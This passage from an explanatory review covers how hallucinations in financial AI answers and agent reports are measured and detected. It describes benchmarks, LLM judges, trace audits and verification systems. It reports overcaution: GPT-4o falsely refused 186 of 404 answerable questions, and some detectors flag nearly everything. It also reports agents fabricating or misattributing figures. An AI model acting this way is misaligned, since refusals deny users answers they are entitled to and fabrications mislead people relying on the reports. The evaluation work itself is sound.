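Llama 3.1 8B caught nearly every error only because it flagged almost every sample. Half of the samples had errors, so flagging every sample would give a precision of 50%.

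Precision would be lower in a service that makes fewer errors. The results imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 11% of the faithful answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers had errors, it would catch 42 of those 50 but also flag about 106 faithful answers, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that real errors are as easy to detect as planted ones.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on errors planted in the same way. In a harder test, where models had to distinguish faithful answers, hallucinations, false refusals and justified refusals, Qwen3-8B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. Its advantage may shrink on errors from other sources. Refusals were the hardest category for nearly all the models, and the commercial models tended to label even justified refusals as mistakes.

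To see which errors occur without planting, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the questions from the 404 faithful samples, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant | 14 | 21 |
| False acceptance | 14 | 44 |
| False refusal | 186 | 3 |
| All types | 214 (53%) | 68 (17%) |

If false refusals count as hallucinations, GPT-4o's hallucination rate is three times Gemini's. If they are excluded, the rate is 7% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini. A refusal contains no unsupported claim about finance, so an evaluation of unsupported claims should count false refusals separately.

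### An error rate from a working service

*K-FinHallu* also reports a field test of a working financial service in Korea. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 as having some kind of error. Financial experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The researchers estimate the hallucination rate as

(960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434) ≈ 21.9%

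This figure assumes that the inspected answers were typical of all 960 flagged ones, but the paper does not describe how the researchers chose which answers to inspect. The 224 confirmed cases make up 9.9% of all answers. If every uninspected flagged answer were also a hallucination, the rate would be 33.1%.

The estimate also assumes that none of the 1,305 answers that passed the first review contained a hallucination. This is probably too optimistic, because assessors can easily miss a believable wrong number. If 5% of those answers contained a hallucination that the assessors missed, the overall rate would be about 25%.

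The error rate here also depends on what counts as an error. The 224 cases include 11 false refusals and 21 irrelevant answers. Without them, the same calculation gives 18.8%. Invented details were the largest group, with 73 cases, and wrong numbers accounted for 22. All of these rates are shares of answers, so the share of claims that were wrong would probably be lower. The flagged errors also included poor handling of deliberate attacks on the system, which suggests that some questions were not typical customer requests.

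### How far to trust an LLM judge

Researchers often support their use of an LLM judge by showing that a second judge agrees with it. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese professional exams, replacing the judge changed no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points. Spörer had other models regrade 100 answers and found 89% to 94% agreement with the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6. This makes it less likely that Claude ranked first because it favored its own answers. But two judges can agree and both be wrong, especially if they see the same incomplete passage.

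Comparing a judge's ratings with people's is a better test of the judge. In *K-FinHallu*, an LLM judge and human reviewers agreed 97% of the time on whether the original answers were correct, about as often as the reviewers agreed with one another. The judge did worse at deciding whether a planted error was of the intended type, which required finer distinctions. It agreed with people 77% of the time on that task, while people agreed with one another 85% of the time.

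Experts also disagree. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), two financial experts checked evidence labels for a multilingual benchmark. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement limits how closely any judge can match a particular expert.

Changing the judge and its instructions can change a score substantially. Caillaut and colleagues scored their finance-adapted Qwen 32B model with their own instructions and with the RAGAS software. Its faithfulness was 85% with their instructions and 78% or 67% with RAGAS, depending on which of two Qwen models was the judge. Its correctness was 82% on their accuracy measure and 47% or 35% on the RAGAS measure.

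Caillaut and colleagues also report a case in which the judge plainly failed. The question asked for a company's operating cash flow in fiscal 2023, and the only passage was a table row with two numbers, $5,641 and $9,108. One model answered "$5,641" and got a faithfulness score of 0.20. Another wrote a full sentence giving $9,108 and got 1.00. Both copied a number from the passage, and the first matched the reference answer of $5,641 million. The researchers suspect that the judge scored the first answer low because it was so short.

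The score of 0.20 is odd, because an answer with one claim can score only 0 or 1 under the formula. But neither answer deserved full marks, because the row had lost its column headings and nothing else in the passage showed which number belonged to 2023.

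## How are agents that search for their own evidence evaluated?

An agent that searches the web chooses its own evidence, so the evaluator has to find out what it read, how current that material was and how reliable the source was. Asked the same question about Meta's advertising revenue, one agent may open the company's annual report, another may open a news article, and a third may open nothing and give a figure the model learned in training. With a RAG system, the evaluator knows which passages the system received and can compare the answer with them.

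### Records, dates and sources

The record of an agent's run, often called a trace, contains its searches, the pages it opened and the results its tools returned. *AgenticFinBench*, the benchmark of 230 requests from real users, counts only retrieved text, tool results and calculations from recorded numbers as evidence. It excludes the agent's own plans and reasoning because an agent could otherwise support a claim just by having written it earlier.

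Some companies show outsiders only part of the record of what their agents did. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied six research agents in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* and had to rebuild the records of the five commercial ones from what their web pages displayed. Grok's page showed no planning steps. In *AgenticFinBench*, the records of two commercial agents, DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro, were incomplete, and the auditor found evidence for only 12% and 1% of their claims, respectively. For the other 16 agents, the share was between 44% and 97%. Some of this gap probably comes from steps the researchers could not see.

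Dates matter because the web changes between the day an expert writes the reference answer and the day an agent takes the test. For time-sensitive questions in *FinFIRST*, a benchmark for financial search agents, the experts who wrote them recorded a cutoff date and the version of each document, so that a later restatement does not make a correct answer look wrong. Agents in *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) search a collection of more than 100 million dated articles, and the search program returns nothing published after the question's cutoff. Some of the criteria test whether a report anticipated later events, which would be meaningless if the agent could look those events up.

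The *FinFIRST* experts rated 138 sources by authority, with regulators' and companies' own documents at the top. Established secondary sources are acceptable if they suit the question and other evidence confirms them. Search-result previews do not count because they can be out of date or lack context. A ranking like this would place the reading notes that misled DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about inflation below the book itself.

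### Correct answers without complete evidence

More than 50 finance professionals wrote questions for *FinFIRST*. A second expert solved each one from scratch, and only about 10% of the proposed questions passed the checks. The final set has 123 questions with 701 scoring criteria. The researchers tested 15 model configurations, all with the same web search, page reader and Python tools.

One question asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. It names two sources, Meta's official disclosures and an annual industry report by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) and the accounting firm PwC.

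| What the answer must contain | Points |
|---|---|
| Meta's official 2025 disclosures as a source | 10 |
| The 2025 IAB/PwC report as a source | 10 |
| Meta's four quarterly figures: $18.259, $20.045, $21.331 and $25.643 billion | 30 |
| The US social media total: $117.70 billion | 20 |
| The sum of the four quarters: $85.278 billion | 10 |
| The division: 85.278 / 117.70 = 72.45% | 10 |
| The result with the right unit and precision | 10 |

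The answer is correct for the question as asked, but it is not Meta's share of the US market, because Meta's figure includes Canada and the total does not. An agent that called it a market share would be making an unsupported claim that none of the seven criteria would detect.

The researchers report how many criteria each model met and how many tasks it completed in full. They also measure how often a correct answer lacks evidence. For this they divide each question's criteria into an answer part and an evidence part. In the Meta question, the last three criteria are the answer part and the first four are the evidence part. If U is the number of correct answers that fail at least one evidence criterion, and S is the number that pass them all, then

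unsupported-correct rate = U / (U + S)

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed in full | Unsupported-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 69.11% | 9.89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 71.54% | 8.70% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.45% | 59.35% | 21.35% |
| Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin | 75.89% | 52.85% | 10.00% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.89% | 44.72% | 34.62% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 63.05% | 37.40% | 21.05% |

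Across all 15 models, 17.48% of correct answers (201 of 1,150) were incompletely supported. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest. Gemini met the same share of criteria as Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin, a model adapted to finance, but more than three times as many of its correct answers were incompletely supported.

A question has 5.7 criteria on average. Claude Opus 5 completed 69% of the tasks. If its misses had been spread at random, it would have completed only about half, so the misses were concentrated in a minority of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's results slightly understate its ability because the researchers counted six missing answers as failures.

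All 15 models scored 5 to 22 percentage points lower on calculating and writing the answer than on finding the raw information. The researchers call this a bottleneck, but part of the gap comes from failed searches, because an agent that misses one of Meta's quarterly figures will also get the sum and the percentage wrong.

A more basic limit of the unsupported-correct rate is that the LLM judge, GLM-5.1, reads only the final answer, not the record of the agent's work. An agent that opened the IAB/PwC report but did not name it fails the evidence criterion, while one that named the report without opening it could pass. The rate therefore measures whether the reader can see the evidence, which is useful to anyone checking the answer, but it doesn't show what the agent read.

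### An audit in two stages

The *AgenticFinBench* researchers do check the record. They first split each answer into claims. An auditing agent then asks two questions about each claim:

1. Does the record support everything important in the claim, including the company, measure, value, unit and period?
2. Is the claim true? The auditor reuses reliable evidence from the record and searches for more if that evidence is missing, weak or contradictory.

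It may answer the second question with "refuted" only if it has evidence for the same period that explicitly conflicts with the claim. Finding no support is not enough. The two answers give four outcomes, which the cases from the first section illustrate:

| Outcome | In the record? | True? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | any verdict | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
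| Verified but ungrounded | no | yes | The cost of capital includes the return shareholders expect |
| Unverified | no | unknown | Core property yields 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high |
| Hallucinated | no | no | Pop Mart's stock was up 16.6% for the year |

The researchers tested 18 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort. The results for eight of them were:

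| Model and harness | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucinated claim | Unverified claims | Verified but ungrounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | 85 | 0.23% | 12.6% | 6.4% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, DSH | 47 | 0.80% | 21.7% | 8.6% | 46.9% |
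| Kimi K3, Kimi hosted | 73 | 0.45% | 22.2% | 3.8% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 41.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 39 | 2.38% | 41.7% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 47.0% | 26.0% | 70.9% |

Across all 18, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Long answers account for much of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 on DSH hallucinated a larger share of its claims than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi, but about half as many of its answers contained a hallucination because they were much shorter. The rate per answer is more relevant to someone who will rely on a whole report.

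The rates for DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro may be too high. If an agent copied a false figure from a page that is missing from its record, the audit would count the figure as hallucinated instead of grounded.

Hallucinations were also more common on complex questions. Averaged over the 18 configurations, they appeared in 12.2% of answers to the simplest questions and 19.6% of answers to the most complex. The simplest group has only ten questions, though.

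### How reliable is the audit?

Senior financial experts labeled samples of claims without knowing which model had written them. The auditor agreed with their final labels on 92.3% of 2,126 claims in the first stage and 91.6% of 1,372 claims in the second. Two experts working separately agreed with each other about as often, 93.1% and 90.3% of the time.

The auditor agreed well with the experts, but hallucinated claims are rare, and the two disagreed on about 8% of claims, several times the highest hallucination rate. Many of those disagreements may be between "true" and "unknown", which would not affect the hallucination rate. The overall agreement doesn't show how often a "refuted" verdict was right, or how many false claims the auditor missed. The researchers rechecked every refuted claim and withdrew the verdict if the evidence did not contradict the answer. This helps prevent wrong refutations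 but doesn't catch false claims that the auditor had not flagged.

The audit used a DeepSeek model, as did four of the 18 configurations. Rescoring the answers against the question-specific criteria with a judge from another company showed no clear sign of favoritism, but that test did not cover the audit.

### What the audit does to the rankings

Each answer gets a score out of 100. The researchers first grade it against criteria written for the question and then subtract penalties for false claims:

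Q = min(M, max(0, W − D))

W is the number of points for the criteria the answer meets, D is the total of the penalties, and M is a cap of 60 that applies after a critical error. The penalty is 3 points for a minor factual error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Several false claims that result from the same mistake receive one penalty. For example, DuMate wrote that the management fee of the BITQ fund paid for active stock selection, but according to its prospectus, the fund tracks an index. That major error lowered the answer's score from 92.5 to 80.5.

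DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi ranked first before the audit, which lowered its score by an average of 7.58 points to 87.84 and moved it to fourth place. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first with 89.20. The top three configurations are within 0.6 points of one another, so their order means little. The size of DeepSeek's loss is more informative because it shows that an answer can meet nearly all of an evaluator's criteria and still contain false statements.

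When the experts compared pairs of answers that the two scores ranked in opposite order, they agreed with the audited score 66.1% of the time and with the original score 19.9% of the time.

### The harness effect

The same model can behave very differently in another harness. The researchers ran three models on three harnesses, and the share of claims that were true but absent from the record was:

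| | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.2% | 15.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 1.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.3% | 12.2% | 46.9% |

With differences between questions removed, the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in this share and the model 8.8%. The rest came from particular combinations of model, harness and question. For the overall quality score, the model explained more of the variation than the harness, 3.7% compared with 2.4%.

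The Pi and DSH harnesses differed in their instructions, tools and settings. Pi came with instructions to search when needed and to cite sources, while DSH sent the model the question with its default instructions. The comparison shows that the setup around a model strongly affects how much of its answer comes from retrieved evidence, but it does not show which part of the setup is responsible.

Whether the agent searches at all is probably one of the main factors in how much of its answer is grounded. The grounded share was 26.3 percentage points higher when the agent had consulted financial data, after adjustment for configuration and question type. Among answers where the agent had retrieved some evidence, the difference was only 8.3 points.

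More grounding did not always mean fewer false claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had its lowest share of ungrounded claims on Pi, yet 41.7% of its answers there contained a hallucination, compared with 13.0% on Codex CLI. Its answers on Pi were nearly twice as long.

Xiao and colleagues also found that their finance harness raised an open-weight model's score on 400 research questions from 25.3% to 32.4%. The harness's additions included tools for valuation and for comparing companies. Even with Claude Opus 5, the score stayed below 45%.

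### What each definition misses

*FinFIRST* treats a true claim without evidence as a fault because the reader cannot trace the answer, while *AgenticFinBench* does not class it as a hallucination, since nothing in it is false. This difference matters most for GPT-6 Astra, where 91% of the claims without evidence were true, and least for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi, where 43% were.

The *AgenticFinBench* researchers call flags on such claims false alarms, which is right for someone who wants to know how often an agent misleads people, but not for an auditor who must trace every figure. The definitions also differ on other kinds of error:

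| Case | *FinFIRST* | *AgenticFinBench* |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the right source but did not name it | Fails a source criterion | Grounded |
| The agent named a source it never opened | Can pass | The figure is ungrounded unless it appears elsewhere in the record |
| The agent copied a false figure from a source | Fails if a criterion covers the figure | Grounded |
| The agent added a false statement that nobody asked for | Usually no effect | Hallucinated if the record does not support it |
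| The agent invented a figure that nobody can check | Fails if a criterion covers the figure | Unverified |

The *AgenticFinBench* definition of hallucination leaves out errors inherited from a tool or source, which is its largest gap. The auditor found 231 claims that were in the record but false. These lower the quality score but don't count toward the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon made 38 of them and about 45 hallucinated claims, so including both would nearly double its rate. The distinction still helps developers, because an error from a data service needs a different fix from one the model made up.

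An invented claim that nobody can check may be counted as unverified rather than hallucinated. The 30.2% annual return that Kimi K2 gave for Duan Yongping's private fund would probably count as unverified. The researchers therefore also report the combined rate of hallucinated and unverified claims, as an upper limit on the hallucination rate. For Gemini 4 Argon that limit is 6.7%, almost 30 times its hallucination rate.

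When an agent copies a number but attributes it to the wrong company or period, the error that *NumTrace* measures, the claim should fail the audit's first stage because the record does not support it as written. The audit checks only what the agent wrote, so it cannot detect missing facts. The *FinFIRST* criteria catch omissions if the experts anticipated them.

### Scores against a reference answer

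The best-known test of financial agents measures correctness and does not examine the record at all. Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025), in *Finance Agent Benchmark*, gave models access to Google and the SEC's filing database and asked them 537 questions written by experts. An LLM judge checked each answer for the main points of the expert's answer and for anything that contradicted it. The best model, o3, scored 46.8%, averaged over nine types of question. The company Vals AI, which maintains the benchmark, has since revised it several times:

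| Version | Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2025 | o3 | 46.8% |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% |
| 2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% |

According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, Gemini 4 Neon (68.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (67.9%) were close behind Claude Fable 5.2 on 19 November 2026. Changes to the test make progress harder to measure from the leaderboard. The top score fell between Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* and version 2, which had harder questions and stricter tolerances for numbers.

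Under the newer grading described in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, an answer scores zero if it fails any "dealbreaker" check, which tests for a fact or number without which the answer is useless. Otherwise, it earns partial credit. When Vals AI required answers to pass every check, scores fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. In June, no model scored above 23% on either of the two hardest question types, financial modeling and past acquisitions.

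These scores are not hallucination rates, because an agent can also lose points for leaving something out, rounding too loosely or disagreeing with a doubtful reference answer. In one published example, the question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2025 or 2020. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The reference answer was that Centene owed none in either year.

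The agent answered that Centene's overall medical costs were 86.2% of premiums in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, above the usual 85% minimum. It also noted that the rules apply to individual plans and states, and cited a report that a Centene subsidiary had to pay $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri in September 2025. The answer scored 60 because the judge marked it wrong for not stating that Centene owed no rebate. If the Missouri report is accurate, the agent's answer was better than the reference answer.

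Longer assignments are harder still. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested agents on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each task came with about 19 files, and the agents had to find the evidence in them and choose between conflicting sources. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, met 57.6% of the grading criteria. The models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs and sometimes found evidence that should have changed the decision but did not act on it.

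### How errors spread during a run

During a long run, an early mistake can affect what the agent does next. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that the invented company bought a competitor in 2024. It may then search for the price of the deal and adjust its growth forecast for an acquisition that never happened. The final report would contain several false claims that all came from the same mistake.

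Zhan and colleagues built DeepHalluBench to study this. It has 100 general research questions, not specifically about finance, and the researchers deliberately chose or created ones that were likely to cause hallucinations. They checked the intermediate notes and plans of six agents as well as the final reports, and measured three kinds of error that matter here:

- **Fabrication:** nothing in the agent's record supports the claim.
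- **Misattribution:** the cited document does not support the claim, but another document the agent retrieved does. (In the earlier sections, misattribution meant a real number presented as a measure of the wrong thing.)
- **Propagation:** the agent plans a step that looks reasonable but rests on an earlier hallucinated claim.

The share of fabricated claims ranged from 9.8% for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. These rates are far higher than most in *AgenticFinBench*, partly because the researchers chose difficult questions and partly because they did not check whether unsupported claims were true. Misattribution ranged from 7.5% for OpenAI's agent to 21.4% for Salesforce's.

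Propagation was rare, with between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned steps resting on an earlier hallucination. The researchers also looked for chains in which one false claim supported or led to another. In the runs by Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains came in the first third of the run. This isn't surprising, because early errors have more time to cause others, but it suggests that checking an agent's early notes would be worthwhile. The links are less certain than the word "chain" implies, because a program inferred them from the content of the claims. The researchers conclude that propagation is one of the main causes of failure, but the low rates they found don't support so strong a claim.

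The researchers made 25 of the 50 short-answer questions impossible to answer by changing a detail in each. Gemini's agent tried to answer all 25. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 20 of them but got none of the 25 answerable questions right. Its overall score of 40% was still the highest of the six agents, so a high overall score doesn't show that an agent can answer questions correctly.

The agents also relied more on passages they found early in a run than on those they found later, even when the later passages were more relevant to the question. An agent that opens the original annual report early may therefore neglect a restatement it finds later, though Zhan and colleagues did not test this with filings.

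## How well do automatic checks catch unsupported claims?

A firm that uses a financial agent every day rarely has reference answers, so it needs a check that works without them and finishes before anyone acts on the result. The check can approve a wrong claim (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). Some checks can also abstain when they lack enough evidence. A check that rejected everything would never make a false accept, so a count of false accepts means little without the counts of false rejects and abstentions.

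### Reading an answer beside its source

The simplest automatic check is an LLM judge that compares the answer with its source. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, built a benchmark for detectors of this kind. They took passages of about 500 tokens from annual reports, announcements of major events, fund summaries and proxy statements. Llama-3.3-70B wrote faithful and made-up answers to questions about these passages, and human experts checked some of them. The researchers then surrounded each passage with other text from real filings, so that the detector had to read up to 30,000 tokens. Detectors did worse as the input got longer, and training a small model on examples from the benchmark helped considerably. (*K-FinHallu* sets detectors a similar task for conversations in Korean.)

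A program can recognize many of the made-up answers in PHANTOM by their length, without reading the filing. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the made-up ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Every made-up answer had at least 28 words, while half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would catch all the made-up answers and pass at least half of the faithful ones, for an accuracy of at least 75%. Some of the benefit of training on PHANTOM could come from this shortcut, which would not catch a short wrong answer such as "$4,892 million".

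To find out which errors a detector misses, Chen and colleagues had a model write new hallucinations in nine categories, with about 454 attempts at each. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the attempts had produced a hallucination. The baseline detector, a language model with a single prompt, missed these shares of them:

| Kind of hallucination | Missed |
|---|---|
| PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |
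| Reasoning errors | 38.2% |
| Drift from the instructions | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inferences | 26.4% |
| Hallucinated reasoning | 23.6% |
| Wrong entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong time | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Invented regulation | 5.3% |

The detector was good at detecting a single changed number but much worse at detecting a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. In most categories, it was also more likely to miss answers that differed a lot from the correct one. The exact rates are a little doubtful because another table in the paper gives the same detector 100% accuracy on time errors.

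The researchers then wrote a two-stage prompt, in which the detector decides whether an answer is a hallucination before it chooses a category. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6% on the yes-or-no decision and from 44.7% to 56.1% on naming the category.

The two-stage prompt gives the detector the correct answer along with the question and the source, so this result doesn't show how well it would work in real use. Comparing two answers is much easier than checking one against a long filing, and an analyst who already had the correct answer wouldn't need a detector. The paper does not give the baseline's prompt, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the two stages.

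Hallucinations also made up 89% of the test's rows, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored 89%, higher than the baseline. The other 431 rows had no errors, but they were failed attempts to write a hallucination rather than ordinary faithful answers. The published counts suggest that the two-stage prompt wrongly flagged roughly 4% to 8% of them, but its false-alarm rate on an agent's normal output is unknown.

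A test of automatic checks needs to include correct material because some models flag nearly everything. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models a checklist of relationships to verify (for example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity) and sets of financial statements from 43 large US companies, each either intact or with one number altered. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the intact sets. One model flagged none of the intact sets and caught every altered one. But when Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in real filings, the same model caught only 79% of the altered sets.

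Misleading evidence can also make a detector less accurate. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested six kinds of detector on 755 human-checked answers about annual reports. With only the text of the filing as evidence, the best detectors had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82 to 0.86. When the evidence also included facts that a language model had extracted from the filings, some of them wrong, the correlation between the detectors' outputs and the human labels fell by 44% to 84% for most detectors. It fell by only 9% for detectors that measure how similar the answer is to each line of the source.

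### Checking and rewriting each claim

FinGround, the system by Guo and colleagues, checks different kinds of claim in different ways and then tries to correct the ones that fail:

1. **Search:** A small model rates the question as simple, moderate or complex, which determines how much searching the system does. Table rows keep their column headings.
2. **Split:** A model divides the answer into claims and labels each with one of six types, such as numerical or regulatory.
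3. **Check:** The system compares a reported number with a table cell, including its unit, period and company. It recomputes a calculated number from a formula template. Each claim is then supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. **Rewrite:** The system replaces each contradicted or unverifiable claim with a new version that cites a paragraph or table cell. If three or more claims fail, it rewrites the whole answer.

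One answer gave Apple's gross margin for the fourth quarter of 2023 as 42.3%. The table had 45.2%, so FinGround changed the number and cited the row and column. Rewriting introduced new errors in 4.1% of 300 claims. For example, one answer said a company's operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points, and FinGround changed this to 1.2. The correct figure was 1.1, because the margin had risen from 22.0% ($10.8 billion of operating income on $49.1 billion of revenue) to 23.1% ($12.1 billion on $52.3 billion).

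FinGround's search is better than that of the systems it competes with, so a plain comparison would not show whether the checking helps. Guo and colleagues therefore also gave the other systems the passages that FinGround had retrieved. They call this a retrieval-equalized comparison. The results on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from earnings reports, were:

| System | Contradicted or unverifiable claims | Correct answers |
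|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original search | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's search | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |

In FinGround, better search lowered the rate of unsupported claims by 7.3 percentage points. Checking and rewriting lowered it by another 7.7 points, removing 68% of the unsupported claims that remained. This second step did not produce more correct answers. FinGround was about as accurate as GPT-4o given the same passages, so the checks mainly improved the statements around the answer.

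A small model trained to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts does the checking. In a separate test, it caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were in fact hallucinated. But on 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth, it caught only 71.4%. Errors of this size are realistic, since Claude Opus 5.5's Exxon Mobil debt figure was 1.3% too low. A stricter numerical test caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

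Guo and colleagues also tried the system for four weeks with 24 analysts at one financial firm, who asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. Twenty of them rated its practical acceptability at least 4 out of 5. The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculated figures. The paper gives the miss rate as 3.8%, but 27 is 1.5% of the questions, so the rate must be a share of a smaller total that the paper doesn't specify. Analysts could report only the misses they noticed, and the pilot had no control group. The pilot therefore provides some evidence that analysts liked the system, but very little about how many errors it missed.

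All of these rates describe older models. The answers in the detection test came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the detector's F1 score was 3 to 4 points lower on answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models make fewer simple mistakes, so neither 11.3% nor 3.6% is a good estimate for an agent in use today, though the method of comparison is likely to remain useful.

### Recomputing an answer from filed data

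FinGround reads its inputs from tables and can pick the wrong cell. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) takes its inputs from tagged XBRL facts instead. A language model reads the question and proposes the metric, period and inputs. A program then looks up the values in the filing's data. When the program can identify an input by its tag, it ignores any figure the model supplied for that input.

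The formula must also come from outside the answer. VeriFin accepts four sources: an operation stated in the question, the calculation relationships that the company files with its XBRL data, a registry of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. If it can't establish the formula or one of the inputs, it abstains.

One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The researchers had removed the total from the income statement but left the two lines that make it up: research and development, at $34,550 million, and selling, general and administrative costs, at $27,601 million. If v is the answer under review, the check has four conditions:

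- x₁ = 34,550
- x₂ = 27,601
- v̂ = x₁ + x₂
- |v̂ − v| ≤ 0.5

The last condition allows for rounding to the nearest million. VeriFin passes the conditions to Z3, a constraint solver, which checks whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true together. The sum is 62,151, so if the agent answered $62,151 million, all four conditions hold and the verdict is "verified". If the agent read the 2024 column and answered $57,467 million, the answer is off by $4,684 million, so the conditions conflict and the verdict is "violated". If VeriFin could not find the research figure for fiscal 2025, the verdict would be "abstain".

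A constraint solver identifies which conditions conflict, but it isn't needed for simple addition. The protection comes from fixing the inputs and the formula independently of the answer. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later system that builds on the same idea, uses ordinary recalculation for these questions.

In their example of why this independence matters, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the total current assets of the chipmaker Texas Instruments at $8,946 million. That is the exact sum of four items in the filing, so the sources and the arithmetic both appeared correct. But the company's own filed formula includes a fifth item, $4,804 million of inventory, which brings the correct total to $13,750 million.

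### What zero false accepts means

Hall and colleagues wrote 600 questions like the one about Apple. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 501 of them correctly. VeriFin accepted 455 of the correct answers and rejected the other 46. It rejected 92 wrong claims, accepted no wrong ones and abstained seven times.

Zero out of 92 does not mean that the true false-accept rate is zero. If VeriFin accepted a share p of all wrong claims, the chance that it would accept none of 92 is (1 − p)⁹². This chance drops to 5% when

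p = 1 − 0.05^(1/92) ≈ 3.2%

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore still compatible with a false-accept rate of about 3%, which would mean approving about 30 of every 1,000 wrong claims.

The calculation also assumes that the 92 claims are typical of the wrong claims VeriFin would check in use, which is doubtful. The researchers built the 600 questions from the calculation relationships that companies file, and VeriFin checks answers against the same relationships, so the test suits it unusually well. On two sets of questions from other sources, VeriFin still accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it abstained on about 20% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers.

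A more accurate answering model makes the result even less informative. GPT-5.5 got 597 of the 600 questions right. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers, but it also rejected 37 correct ones, so a reviewer would have to look at 40 rejections to find three errors. Catching three out of three is also compatible with VeriFin accepting as many as 63% of wrong answers in the long run.

VeriFin rejected some correct answers because it misread the question. It compared one correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts from fiscal 2026, and in another case it treated the value of property after depreciation as the value before depreciation. The solver cannot detect such mistakes because it tests only the conditions it receives. If VeriFin and the agent misread a question in the same way, a wrong answer could pass.

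VeriFin cannot check many of the claims in a financial analysis. It can check a number only if tagged facts and a documented formula determine what the number should be. It cannot check whether revenue rose "mainly because of price increases" or whether a forecast is reasonable. It also could not have caught GPT-6 Astra's answer of 256 Take-Two shares, because the available tags don't capture what 13F holdings mean. If a company filed a wrong number, VeriFin will pass an answer that repeats it.

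Rejecting an answer can also lead the model to correct it. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 23% of its rejected answers when the researchers only asked it to try again, and 41% when they told it which conditions had failed. The two rates come from different sets of answers, so they give only a rough idea of how much it helps to name the failed conditions.

### Checking agents' longer answers

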